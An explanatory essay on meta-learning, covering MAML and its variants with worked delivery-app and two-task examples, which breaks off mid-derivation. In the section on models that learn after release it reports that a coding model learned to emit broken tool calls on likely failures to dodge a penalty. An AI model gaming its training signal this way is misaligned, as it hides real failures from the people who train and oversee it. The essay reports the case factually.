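# Meta-learning as implicit self-knowledge of how a network's parameters should change

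## What does it mean to train a network to change well?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, aims to improve the learning process itself. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with the conventional approach, in which a fixed learning algorithm solves each task from scratch. A meta-learning system uses its experience of many tasks to learn the next one faster or from less data.

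One family of meta-learning methods trains a neural network so that a few small adjustments to its parameters will later improve it sharply. Nothing inside the network describes those adjustments. It is natural to say that the network implicitly knows how it should change, but whether this is literally true depends on what the training does and what counts as knowing.

### Parameters, loss and gradient updates

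A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters (written θ), that determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of parameters, but one is enough to show how training works. Suppose a food-delivery app estimates a trip's duration by multiplying its distance by a single rate, θ, in minutes per kilometre. In a congested city, every trip is 2 kilometres long and takes 10 minutes. If θ is 3, the app predicts 6 minutes, which is 4 too few.

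The loss measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice is the squared error, which is 16 here. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which tells us how fast and in which direction the loss changes as the parameter increases. Here it is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16, so the loss falls as the rate goes up. A gradient update multiplies the gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. A step size of 0.1 takes the rate from 3 to 4.6, the prediction becomes 9.2 minutes, and the loss drops to 0.64. A step size of 0.25 takes the rate from 3 to 7, the prediction becomes 14 minutes, and the loss is 16 again. Both updates used the same correct gradient, but it gives only the slope at the point where the update begins. The update rule is the whole procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, including the step size and the number of steps.

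Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on data from a new setting, as when the delivery company opens in another town. There is often little new data, so the model may overfit, meaning that it learns chance details of its examples. If the courier had a puncture on the first evening and a short trip took 40 minutes as a result, an app that matched that trip exactly would mislead later customers. Developers therefore test a fine-tuned model on data they did not use to update it.

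### Scoring a network after it has changed

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss as they stand. Somebody has to fix the conditions of that search beforehand, including the initial parameters and the update rule. Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, label these settings meta-knowledge, ω, and define meta-learning as the search for the best ones. Slightly simplified, their definition is:

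$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}(g_{\omega}(\mathcal{T}))\big]$$

Here $g_\omega$ is the learning procedure, which takes a task $\mathcal{T}$ and returns adapted parameters, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the loss of those parameters on that task. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, which determines how often training samples each task. The formula does not include the loss before adaptation. The search uses two loops. The inner loop adapts the network to one task through simulated updates, which stand in for the real updates it will undergo later. The outer loop then changes $\omega$ according to how well the adapted network performed.

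The difference can be large even with one parameter. Suppose the delivery company opens half its new branches in congested cities like the one above, and half in small towns with clear roads, where every trip is 1 kilometre long and takes 2 minutes. Each branch gets one gradient update on its first trip, with a step size of 0.1. The company must pick one starting rate for all the branches.

| Starting rate | Average loss before the update | Average loss after the update |
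|---|---|---|
| 4.4 (best without updating) | 3.6 | 1.87 |
| 2.6 (best after one update) | 11.7 | 0.58 |

Ordinary training would settle on a rate of 4.4 and meta-learning on 2.6. The lower rate gives very poor predictions in the cities at first. But the long trips there produce large gradients, so a single update removes 80 per cent of the error in a city's rate, compared with only 20 per cent in a small town's. It is therefore better to start close to the right rate for the towns and let the update correct the rate for the cities.

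That starting point is good only for a particular step size and mix of branches. With a step size of 0.25, the update from 2.6 overshoots in the cities, and the average loss after the update is 11.6, compared with 1.4 from a start of 4.4. If nine in ten branches opened in cities, the best start for a step size of 0.1 would rise to about 4.1.

Ordinary training cannot reach 2.6, because every move toward it from 4.4 raises the present loss. *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) identifies a similar short-sightedness within a single training run. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.01 on another. The gradient of accuracy favours the easy image, because a small push raises its probability about nine times as much. It does so even when enough training remains to learn the hard image, whose probability could rise much further. On ImageNet, a large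 collection of labelled photographs, a standard network that followed the exact gradient of expected accuracy reached 4.2%. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the same step size, it reached 62%. Weighting each example by what it could still gain in the remaining training raised this to 67.5%. Osband designed that weighting by hand, for one run on one dataset, so this is not meta-learning, but it shows that whether a loss takes later updates into account can make a large difference.

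In meta-learning research, the tasks are often small classification problems. Omniglot, one of the datasets that Huisman and colleagues describe, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A task might consist of five characters with one drawing of each. The inner loop updates the network on those five drawings, and the network is then scored on new drawings of the same characters. Experimenters finally test it on characters that did not appear in meta-training. Multi-task learning has no such test, since it trains a model to do well on a fixed set of tasks. Transfer learning is closer to meta-learning because it also uses earlier training to help with a new task. However, it need not optimise the earlier training for that purpose, and ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning does not.

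More recently, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a language model take gradient updates on the text it is processing, which researchers call test-time training. They criticised earlier work for optimising the model for its loss "out of the box" and then updating it anyway. In a small demonstration, they removed a language model's attention, the mechanism that gives it access to earlier words, so that only the updates could carry information forward. The updates helped only slightly when the model had first been trained conventionally, but when it had been trained for its loss after updating, it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

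### Where a disposition to change well can lie

Readiness to learn can be built into a network that modifies itself, a separate update rule, or the starting parameters. Researchers studied these three approaches in roughly that order.

Schmidhuber (1987), in the thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that a system can learn how to learn only by applying its strategies to themselves. He wrote that this requires "an initial representation of the system that allows it to introspect and ..." its relevant parts. His experiments produced no concrete case of self-reference, and he thought the computers of the day were far too weak for it. In the early 1990s he designed neural networks that could modify their own weights. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, call this perhaps the most general approach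 to meta-learning, but add that its generality made the learning rules very difficult to train.

Language models have revived the idea. In SEAL (*Self-Adapting Language Models*), a model generates its own fine-tuning data and instructions for the update, and further training then changes its weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used no gradients. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model code access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a limited number of test runs. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new mathematics problems, though it withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in that series. Three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. In this set-up the reasons for a change are visible, because the model works on a copy of its weights, takes measurements,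 and writes a short rationale before writing the new values.

Around 1990 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put the adjustable part somewhere else. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* treats the rule for changing a connection between neurons as a function with parameters of its own, which gradient descent or a genetic algorithm can tune. Andrychowicz and colleagues later built a learned optimizer on the same principle. A small recurrent network with parameters φ receives the gradients of another network and outputs the changes to make:

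$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

The network being trained starts with random parameters. Everything meta-learning has contributed is in φ, so any knowledge the system may have about parameter changes is one network's knowledge about another.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduces MAML, a method that meta-learns only a network's starting parameters, θ. MAML uses plain gradient descent as the update rule and adds no further parameters. It trains θ to minimize the loss that remains after one or a few updates, which the paper describes as training the model "to be easy to fine-tune". The resulting meta-initialization has the same form as any other set of parameters.

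### As if it knew

In 1987, Schmidhuber held that a system needs a representation of itself in order to improve how it learns. A network trained with MAML, which was published in 2017, has no explicit self-model, meaning an internal description of itself that it can consult or report. The update rule is in the training code, outside the network, and the gradients arrive only with the data of a new task. This does not quite refute Schmidhuber, who wanted a system that could keep revising its own methods, whereas MAML improves a starting point and then stops. But the network behaves as if it knew how its parameters should change, and describing it this way conflates three claims.

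One meaning is that the network adapts well. Researchers can settle whether it does by giving a meta-trained network and an ordinary one the same updates on the same unfamiliar tasks, then comparing their losses. Tandon and colleagues' simplified language model passed a test of this kind.

Good adaptation does not show that a network represents anything, in the sense of having content that could be right or wrong. A key turns its lock without describing it, and the way someone filed the metal fully explains the fit. Those who think the network does represent something can reply that a representation need not be a separate item inside the system, and that its content may be tacit in how the whole system operates.

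A further claim is that the network represents its own parameters and how updates will move them. The starting rate of 2.6 shows why this is hard to decide. It could be information about places, since trips run at 2 minutes per kilometre in the towns and 5 in the cities. It could also be information about updates, since one step corrects most of the error in a city and little of it in a town. The number depends on both, so we can't tell from it alone which one the network represents. Finn and colleagues offered two similar readings of MAML. Training may build internal features that suit many tasks, or it may make the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to small changes in the parameters. If the features account for most of MAML's success, the claim of self-knowledge loses much of its support.

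### Models that go on learning after release

Training a network to change well matters little in practice if the network stops changing on release, as most language models still do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as largely static, because learning new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is drawing on notes in a separate database, and its parameters don't change.

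Developers have begun to move away from that arrangement. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace a shift from a single training stage towards learning during use, where what the system takes from one input must affect how it handles later ones. The company Cursor already retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that a new version can go out as often as every five hours, after a round of tests, though they describe no meta-learning. They also report that the pipeline at one stage discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty for failing.

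Yejin Choi, a co-author of the test-time training work with Tandon and Dalal, warned at Davos in early 2026 that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning, Transformer reported. Goemans and colleagues write that a safe model could drift if malicious users feed it poisoned data or if it accidentally loses its safety training. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that freezing a model is also risky, because a fixed system in a changing world either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which has its own risks.

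Meta-training makes a network harder to evaluate before release. A test at that stage measures the network's current performance, while meta-training has optimised its performance after further updates. In the delivery example, the starting point that did worst before the update did best after it. An evaluator might hope to find signs of the coming changes inside the network, if any exist. Otherwise, the only way to find out is to run the updates on every kind of data that users might supply and test the results.

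## How does meta-training choose a starting point for updates that have not happened yet?

The delivery company could find its best starting rate with algebra because it had only one parameter and two kinds of branch. A neural network has far too many parameters for that, and its developers know the future tasks only through samples. MAML therefore simulates updates and calculates how a slightly different starting point would have changed their results.

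### One round of MAML

Finn and colleagues begin with random parameters θ and repeat four steps until training ends:

1. Sample a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task, draw a few examples and take one gradient step from θ. This gives adapted parameters, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$, where α is the inner loop's step size.
3. Draw fresh examples from the same task and measure the loss of the adapted parameters on them.
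4. Add up these losses, differentiate the sum with respect to the original θ, and move θ a small step downhill.

The adapted parameters then go in the bin, and the next round begins from the new θ.

Step 3 uses fresh examples so that the outer loop does not reward overfitting.

### Differentiating through an update

Step 4 is unusual because the loss is measured at θ′, but the outer loop needs its slope with respect to θ. The calculation must therefore include how θ′ would change if θ changed.

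In the delivery company's cities, an update with a step size of 0.1 moves the rate from 3 to 4.6. At 3.1 the gradient is slightly smaller in magnitude (−15.2 instead of −16), so the step is shorter and ends at 4.62. Raising the start by 0.1 therefore raises the result by only 0.02. In a small town, where the right rate is 2, the update moves the rate from 3 to 2.8 and from 3.1 to 2.88, so the same change in the start raises the result by 0.08.

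In symbols, for one parameter:

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta} = \frac{d}{d\theta}\big[\theta - \alpha L'(\theta)\big] = 1 - \alpha L''(\theta)$$

$L''$ is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. It is 8 in the cities and 2 in the towns, so the factors are 0.2 and 0.8.

With many parameters, the curvature becomes the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter, and the number 1 becomes the identity matrix, I. The chain rule then gives the meta-gradient, the slope that the outer loop follows. For one task it is:

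$$\nabla_{\theta} L_i^{\text{fresh}}(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_{\theta} L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_i'} L_i^{\text{fresh}}(\theta_i')$$

The last term is the gradient of the loss at the adapted parameters. The bracket, I − α × Hessian, converts it into a gradient with respect to the starting parameters. The bracket is needed because moving the start also changes the inner loop's gradient, and therefore its step. A change in the start carries through to the adapted parameters almost unaltered where the loss is nearly flat, but where the curvature is high (up to 1/α), the inner step cancels most of the change, so the task has little influence on where the start should be.

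*An Interactive Introduction to Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Müller, Ploner and colleagues) extends the derivation to several inner steps, where the bracket becomes a product with one factor for each step. As the inner loop gets longer, the adapted parameters depend less on where they began, which makes it harder to choose a starting point. Longer loops also take more computation and memory. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Software can avoid writing it out, but the usual method keeps every inner step in memory until the calculation has worked back through them all.

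None of this apparatus survives meta-training, because the outer loop discards the second derivatives once it has adjusted θ.

### Two tasks and one parameter

A smaller example shows how the factor affects the starting point. The model has one parameter, θ, and is trained on two tasks equally often. The flat task has its optimum at 0 and a curvature of 1, so its loss is ½θ². The steep task has its optimum at 1 and a curvature of 9, so its loss is ½ × 9(θ − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, one update leaves 90 per cent of the distance to the optimum on the flat task and 10 per cent on the steep one.

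| Start | Summed loss before the update | Flat task after | Steep task after | Summed loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (ordinary training) | 0.45 | 0.32805 | 0.00045 | 0.3285 |
| 0.1 (MAML) | 3.65 | 0.00405 | 0.03645 | 0.0405 |

With a starting point of 0.1, the steep task accounts for 3.645 of the initial loss of 3.65, and one update removes 99 per cent of the steep task's loss. With a starting point of 0.9, most of the loss comes from the flat task, and one update removes only 19 per cent of that task's loss. MAML therefore chooses a starting point close to the flat task's optimum, because the update will remove most of the steep task's error.

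From a start of 0.5, ordinary training raises the parameter, while MAML lowers it. Ordinary training uses the slope of the present loss, which is 0.5 on the flat task and −4.5 on the steep one. MAML uses the slope of the loss after an update, which is 0.405 on the flat task and −0.045 on the steep one.

Like the delivery company's 2.6, the MAML start is good only if the planned step takes place, and at the planned size.

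### Which tasks determine the start

After one update on a quadratic task with curvature a and optimum c, the loss is ½a(1 − αa)²(θ − c)². This has the same form as the loss before the update, with a(1 − αa)² in place of a. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derive the resulting starting point, which is an average of the tasks' optima weighted by a(1 − αa)². In the two-task example, the weights are 0.81 and 0.09, which gives 0.1. The same rule gives the delivery company's 2.6.

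*Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) extends the result to K updates, where the exponent becomes 2K. With two updates, the best starting point in the example is 0.0014, almost exactly the flat task's optimum.

For quadratic losses, MAML is equivalent to ordinary training with different weights on the tasks. Ordinary training would also settle on 0.1 if it sampled the flat task 81 times as often as the steep one, so you couldn't tell from the result which procedure produced it. The equivalence is not exact in a neural network, because the curvature of the loss varies with the parameters.

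Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2022), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, ask when the reweighting is worth its cost. They analyse linear regression, where a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The curvature of a task is then $\Sigma_i$, the covariance of its inputs, so inputs that vary more make the loss steeper. When each task supplies plenty of examples for the update, the MAML start is:

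$$\theta_{\text{MAML}} = \mathbb{E}[Q_i]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[Q_i\theta_i^*], \qquad Q_i \approx \Sigma_i(I-\alpha\Sigma_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the optimum of task i, and the formula is the same weighted average in many dimensions. Collins and colleagues call a task hard if gradient descent approaches its optimum slowly, so the flat task is the hard one. Ordinary training weights the tasks by $\Sigma_i$ alone and settles near the easy tasks' optima.

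A task with a very flat loss also has little influence on the chosen starting point. With one parameter, the weight a(1 − αa)² is greatest at a curvature of 1/(3α), about 3.3 in the example, and falls to zero as the curvature approaches 0 or 1/α. At 1/α, one update solves the task from any starting point. Near 0, the starting point hardly affects the loss.

The proviso about plentiful examples matters a great deal, because with few examples the inner loop follows a noisy gradient, and the noise does most harm on steep tasks. Collins and colleagues' full formula includes an extra term for this noise. In the two-task example with normally distributed inputs, the formula gives a best start of 0.95 for one example per update, 0.66 for ten and 0.23 for a hundred. With a single example, the MAML start is even closer to the steep task's optimum than the ordinary start is, because starting near that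 optimum keeps the noisy step small, so it does less damage. Since people mostly use MAML when they have few examples, the rule that it starts near the hard tasks needs to be applied with care.

Where examples are plentiful, Collins and colleagues can say how much MAML gains. They consider easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, with a step size at which one update solves an easy task completely. MAML can then start at the centre of the hard tasks' optima, and the error left after the update comes only from the spread of those optima, $r_H$ (their variance in each dimension). If the hard tasks are much flatter than the easy ones, ordinary training starts near the centre of the easy tasks. That centre lies a distance R from the hard tasks' centre, again per dimension, so the error left on the hard tasks is proportional to $R^2 + r_H$. The ratio of the two errors is:

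$$\frac{\text{error left from the ordinary start}}{\text{error left from the MAML start}} \approx 1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

If $R^2$ equals $r_H$, MAML halves the error, and if $R^2$ is nine times $r_H$, MAML cuts the error to a tenth. MAML therefore helps a lot only when tasks differ in hardness and the hard tasks' optima are close together and far from the easy tasks' optima. If the hard optima are scattered, no single starting point is near them all, and if they lie among the easy ones, ordinary training already starts in the right place.

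The evidence for neural networks is less precise. Collins and colleagues study a two-layer network with two tasks. They prove that if the tasks differ enough in hardness, then within a region around both optima, MAML settles where the loss has a smaller slope on the hard task than on the easy one.

Collins and colleagues also ran tests on Omniglot's handwritten characters. An easy task took five characters from five different alphabets, and a hard task took all five from one. When the hard tasks came from five alphabets in training and five others in testing, MAML reached 81.2% on new hard tasks. With one alphabet for each (Sanskrit for training and Bengali for testing), it reached 95.4%, while ordinary training stayed below 50% in both cases. This agrees with the theory if using a single alphabet brings the hard tasks' optima closer together, but the researchers assumed that and did not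 measure it. Tasks with similar letters are also not necessarily hard in the technical sense of having a flat loss.

On small colour photographs, MAML's advantage over ordinary training also depended on how often hard tasks occurred in meta-training. A hard task meant distinguishing 20 categories given one example of each. When 99% of training tasks were hard, MAML scored 21.7% on new hard tasks and ordinary training scored 9.5%. When only 1% were hard, the scores were 11.8% and 8.2%.

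### The results of 2017

Finn and colleagues first demonstrated MAML on a toy problem. Each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and a small network had to predict the whole curve from a few points. They meta-trained the network to minimize its loss after one update on ten points. For comparison, they trained another network on all the waves in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it.

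The meta-trained network could fit a new wave from five points, while the ordinary network overfitted badly. Even when all five points lay in one half of the range, the meta-trained network filled in the other half. It also kept improving over further updates, although meta-training had scored its performance only after the first.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, explain why ordinary training fails here, using a slightly altered problem in which every phase is equally likely. The peaks and troughs cancel, so ordinary training learns the best single prediction, which is zero everywhere. But a network trained with MAML also outputs roughly zero before it sees any data from a new wave. The two networks compute nearly the same function before the update, yet they respond quite differently to the same update.

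The image results attracted more attention. MiniImageNet contains small photographs from ImageNet, and a typical task is to sort images into five unfamiliar categories after seeing one example of each. Guessing would score 20%, and MAML scored 48.7%. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning scored 28.9%, and matching networks, which compare a new image directly with the examples and need no updates, scored 43.6%. On Omniglot, MAML scored 95.8% at recognizing 20 characters after seeing one drawing of each.

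These scores were among the best of their time, but other methods have long since surpassed them. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026) lists MAML at 49.2% on the same MiniImageNet task with a larger network. Matching networks, which scored below MAML in 2017, reach 65.6% with that network, and a method from 2021 reaches 74.5% with an even larger one.

MAML training was also unreliable. In *How to Train Your MAML*, Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) show three runs that differed only in their random seed, two of which became unstable. Their own implementation of MAML reached 91.3% on the 20-character task, where Finn and colleagues had reported 95.8%. They attribute the instability to the long chain of multiplications through repeated copies of the network, which can make gradients explode or vanish. Their improved version, MAML++, counts the loss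 after every inner step instead of only the last, and learns a separate step size for each layer at each step. It scored 97.65% on the 20-character task and 52.15% on MiniImageNet.

### Leaving out the second derivatives

Much of MAML's extra computation comes from the Hessian, so Finn and colleagues also tried replacing the factor I − α × Hessian with I. This first-order version still takes the inner step and measures the slope at the adapted parameters. It then applies that slope unchanged to the starting point, as though moving the starting point would move the adapted parameters by the same amount, so it ignores how the inner step depends on the starting point.

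In the two-task example, each task's weight becomes a(1 − αa), which is 0.9 for both, so the first-order start is 0.5. The summed loss after an update from this start is 0.1125, about a third of the loss from the ordinary start and nearly three times the loss from the MAML start.

On MiniImageNet, the shortcut of ignoring second derivatives lowered accuracy only slightly, from 48.70% to 48.07%, and made the computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues concluded that most of MAML's improvement comes from measuring the slope after the update. As a partial explanation, they suggested that networks of the kind they used are almost linear, so their second derivatives are close to zero.

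That explanation is incomplete, because a squared loss is curved even when the model is linear. Müller and colleagues write out the Hessian of such a loss, and one part of it contains only the network's first derivatives. For example, the delivery app's prediction is linear in its rate, but the loss in the cities has a curvature of 8.

Nichol and colleagues offer a more convincing reason. Write $g_1$ and $H_1$ for the gradient and Hessian at the start on the examples used for the update, and $g_2$ and $H_2$ for those on the fresh examples. For small step sizes, the two versions follow these slopes:

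$$g_{\text{MAML}} \approx g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 - \alpha H_1 g_2$$

$$g_{\text{first-order}} \approx g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$$

Following $g_2$ alone would be ordinary training. The two Hessian terms are equal on average, and they move the starting point towards parameters where the two gradients point the same way, so that a step on one batch of examples also helps with the other. The shortcut keeps one of these terms, and therefore about half of the difference between MAML and ordinary training. It doesn't need to compute second derivatives, because a gradient measured at the adapted parameters already reflects the curvature between them and the starting point.

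The first-order version is sometimes less accurate than full MAML. On the task with 20 Omniglot characters and one drawing of each, Nichol and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy for the first-order version and 95.8% for full MAML. Fallah and colleagues prove that the first-order version generally does not reach MAML's solution, and that the gap grows with the step size and with the differences between tasks. They propose estimating the missing term from gradients at two nearby points, much as comparing starting rates of 3 and 3.1 revealed the curvature in the delivery example.

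Nichol and colleagues' method, Reptile, is even simpler. It takes several ordinary training steps on a task, then moves the starting point part of the way towards where those steps end. With one step per task, this is ordinary training. The terms that align gradients appear only with two or more steps.

Researchers still choose between these versions based on the computing resources they have. Antoniou and colleagues used the shortcut for the first 50 passes of training and the full gradient afterwards, and saw no exploding gradients in those runs. *ForeSplat* (2026) applies the shortcut to a network that produces 3D scenes for later refinement, which keeps memory use constant regardless of how many refinement steps the training simulates. *Few-Shot Left Atrial Wall Segmentation in 3D LGE MRI via Meta-Learning* (2026) uses the full version despite its greater computing demands, because outlining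 the wall of a heart chamber in a scan requires precise boundaries.

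## Is a meta-trained network ready to change, or does it hardly need to?

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested versions of the two explanations that Finn and colleagues offered for MAML's success, calling them rapid learning and feature reuse. Under rapid learning, a few updates to the starting parameters cause large and useful changes throughout the network. Under feature reuse, the network's layers already extract features that suit new tasks, such as fur or wheels in a photograph, so they need little change.

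The last layer, called the head, has to change under both explanations. A typical classifier in these experiments has five outputs, and each task assigns them to different categories, so the first output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. No single starting point can be right for every assignment. The explanations differ only in how they treat the body, which is everything before the head. If MAML works by rapid learning, the body's features should change during the updates, and preventing the change should lower accuracy. If it works by feature reuse, the features should change little, and freezing them should have little effect on accuracy.

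### Holding the body still

Raghu and colleagues took the small network from the original MAML experiments and meta-trained it on MiniImageNet. Its body has four convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. They then gave it new tasks and let the inner loop update only some of the layers.

| Layers held fixed during the updates | Accuracy, one example per category | Accuracy, five examples |
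|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing the whole body lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with one example and 2.1 points with five. The runs varied by about half a point, so with five examples the body's updates probably contributed something. But updating the head alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the 20% expected from guessing.

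The researchers also compared each layer's outputs before and after the updates, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which scores similarity from 0 to 1. The layers of the body scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. CCA doesn't detect changes that only recombine a layer's outputs linearly, but the weights in the body had also moved very little. This pattern had appeared by a third of the way through meta-training. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) repeated the measurement on MiniImageNet and found even less change.

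### Doing without the inner loop

Raghu and colleagues then removed the body's inner-loop updates from meta-training as well, and called this method ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". The inner loop adapts only the head, while the outer loop still trains the whole network.

NIL ("no inner loop") goes further than ANIL. It trains a network with ANIL and then removes the head. To classify a new image, it compares the image's features with those of the labelled examples and gives the most weight to the most similar ones, as matching networks do. No parameters change during this step.

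| Method | What changes on a new task | Omniglot, 20 characters, one example | MiniImageNet, one example | MiniImageNet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All layers | 93.7% | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ANIL | Head only | 96.2% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | Nothing | 96.7% | 48.0% | 62.2% |

ANIL also performed well in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. On a simulated robot that had to work out which way to run, it earned more than twice MAML's reward. ANIL was 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast in use.

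The inner loop is still useful during meta-training, because simulated updates to the head produce better features, even though the finished network can work without real updates. Raghu and colleagues trained the same body in several ways and tested each version without a head on five-example MiniImageNet tasks. Features trained with MAML or ANIL scored about 62%. Features from ordinary classification of all the training categories scored 54.4%, and untrained random features scored 43.2%. Training on all the tasks at once with a single shared head did worst, at 34.2%.

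Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*, explain why in a simplified model. Each task has d inputs, but the right answer depends on only k combinations of them, which are the same for every task. The body is a matrix B that should extract those combinations (the correct matrix is $B_*$), and the head w weights them. Once B is right, a new task needs a number of examples that grows with k instead of d. In ordinary training all n tasks in a batch share one head, and each training step of size β changes B as follows:

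$$B \leftarrow B\,(I - \beta\, w w^\top) + \beta\, B_*\, \bar{w}_*\, w^\top$$

Here $\bar{w}_*$ is the average of the tasks' correct heads, $w_{*,i}$. In the first-order version of ANIL, the inner loop has already fitted a separate head $w_i$ to each task:

$$B \leftarrow B\Big(I - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top\Big) + B_*\,\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i w_{*,i}\, w_i^\top$$

In both formulas, the first term removes some of the old content of B and the second adds some of the correct content. With a single head, a step can correct B in only one direction, and in simulations that direction hardly varied during training. Separate heads point in many directions, so a single step corrects B in all k directions if the tasks are diverse. Updating the body in the inner loop can interfere with this correction, and the proof for full MAML requires a better initial B than the proof for ANIL.

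### Networks whose features do change

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reverses ANIL. Its inner loop updates the body and freezes the head, so the network can learn a new task only by changing its features. With five examples per category, BOIL scored 66.5% on MiniImageNet, against 61.8% for MAML and 63.0% for ANIL. The gap widened when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. After meta-training on photographs of cars, BOIL scored 44.5% on MiniImageNet's general categories, against 30.6% for MAML and 35.4% for ANIL. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings favoured BOIL, but report that its best result also beats the others' best.

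They also classified images without the head, as NIL does, before and after the inner loop updated the body. All the networks compared were meta-trained on MiniImageNet.

| Method | MiniImageNet before | MiniImageNet after | Cars before | Cars after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 64.6% | 64.5% | 47.7% | 47.5% |
| ANIL | 66.1% | 66.1% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| BOIL | 32.0% | 64.6% | 30.3% | 50.4% |

A single update doubled the accuracy of BOIL's features on MiniImageNet, mostly by changing the last convolutional layer. This is rapid learning, and it shows that meta-training can produce a network whose body is ready to change. But the update only made BOIL's features as accurate as MAML's were from the start. On the cars dataset, BOIL's features ended less than a point ahead of ANIL's, which did not change at all. At least on these two datasets, then, the evidence that changing features are better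 than fixed ones is weaker than the headline scores suggest.

Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-ticket*, traced the difference to what the outer loop adjusts. They found that the gradients reaching the top of MAML's body shrink almost to nothing during meta-training. Their method keeps the network's random initial weights and learns which connections to delete, and its gradients stay substantial. On unfamiliar kinds of image, it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than MAML-based methods.

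They offer a rough argument for why MAML's gradients vanish. With a small step size, the outer loop follows nearly the ordinary slope of the loss, so once it settles, the inner loop has almost no slope left to follow. This assumes that the slope vanishes on each task, but the slopes may instead cancel out across tasks. In the earlier example with a flat and a steep task, the slope on the steep task is still −8.1 at MAML's starting point of 0.1, and the update uses it effectively.

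How much a meta-trained network changes when it adapts depends on the tasks as well as the algorithm. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) kept MAML fixed and varied the tasks. In one series, each task was to imitate a small random network whose lower layers differed from task to task. They measured change as 1 minus the CCA similarity, which is about 0.1 on MiniImageNet. It was 0.36 with 200 of the imitation tasks, and 0.44 with an unlimited supply of the sine waves that Finn and colleagues had used in 2017. MAML therefore seems to work differently on sine waves, its first demonstration, than on MiniImageNet, its best-known benchmark.

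Miranda and colleagues propose to report this number as a network's "degree of meta-learning". That name overstates what the number measures, which is how far features move, whether or not the move helps. The networks that scored 0.36 were getting worse on new tasks as meta-training continued.

In some cases, the distinction hardly applies. In Collins and colleagues' analysis of linear regression with easy and hard tasks, MAML can gain a great deal without learning any shared representation, simply by starting from a better initialization.

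### Fixed features that suit an update

A toy model from *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (Arnold, Iqbal and Sha, 2019) shows a blind spot in the freezing test. Each task is a straight line through the origin, with a slope s that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The model has one parameter, c, and predicts $\hat{y} = cx$. MAML starts it at c = 0, and one update with step size α moves c to αs, which is only part of the way to s when α is below 1.

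Now add a redundant parameter, so that $\hat{y} = abx$. The model can draw exactly the same lines as before, but MAML has a new option, which is to start at a = 0 and $b = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. One update then gives:

$$a \leftarrow 0 + \alpha\, b\, s = \sqrt{\alpha}\, s, \qquad ab = s$$

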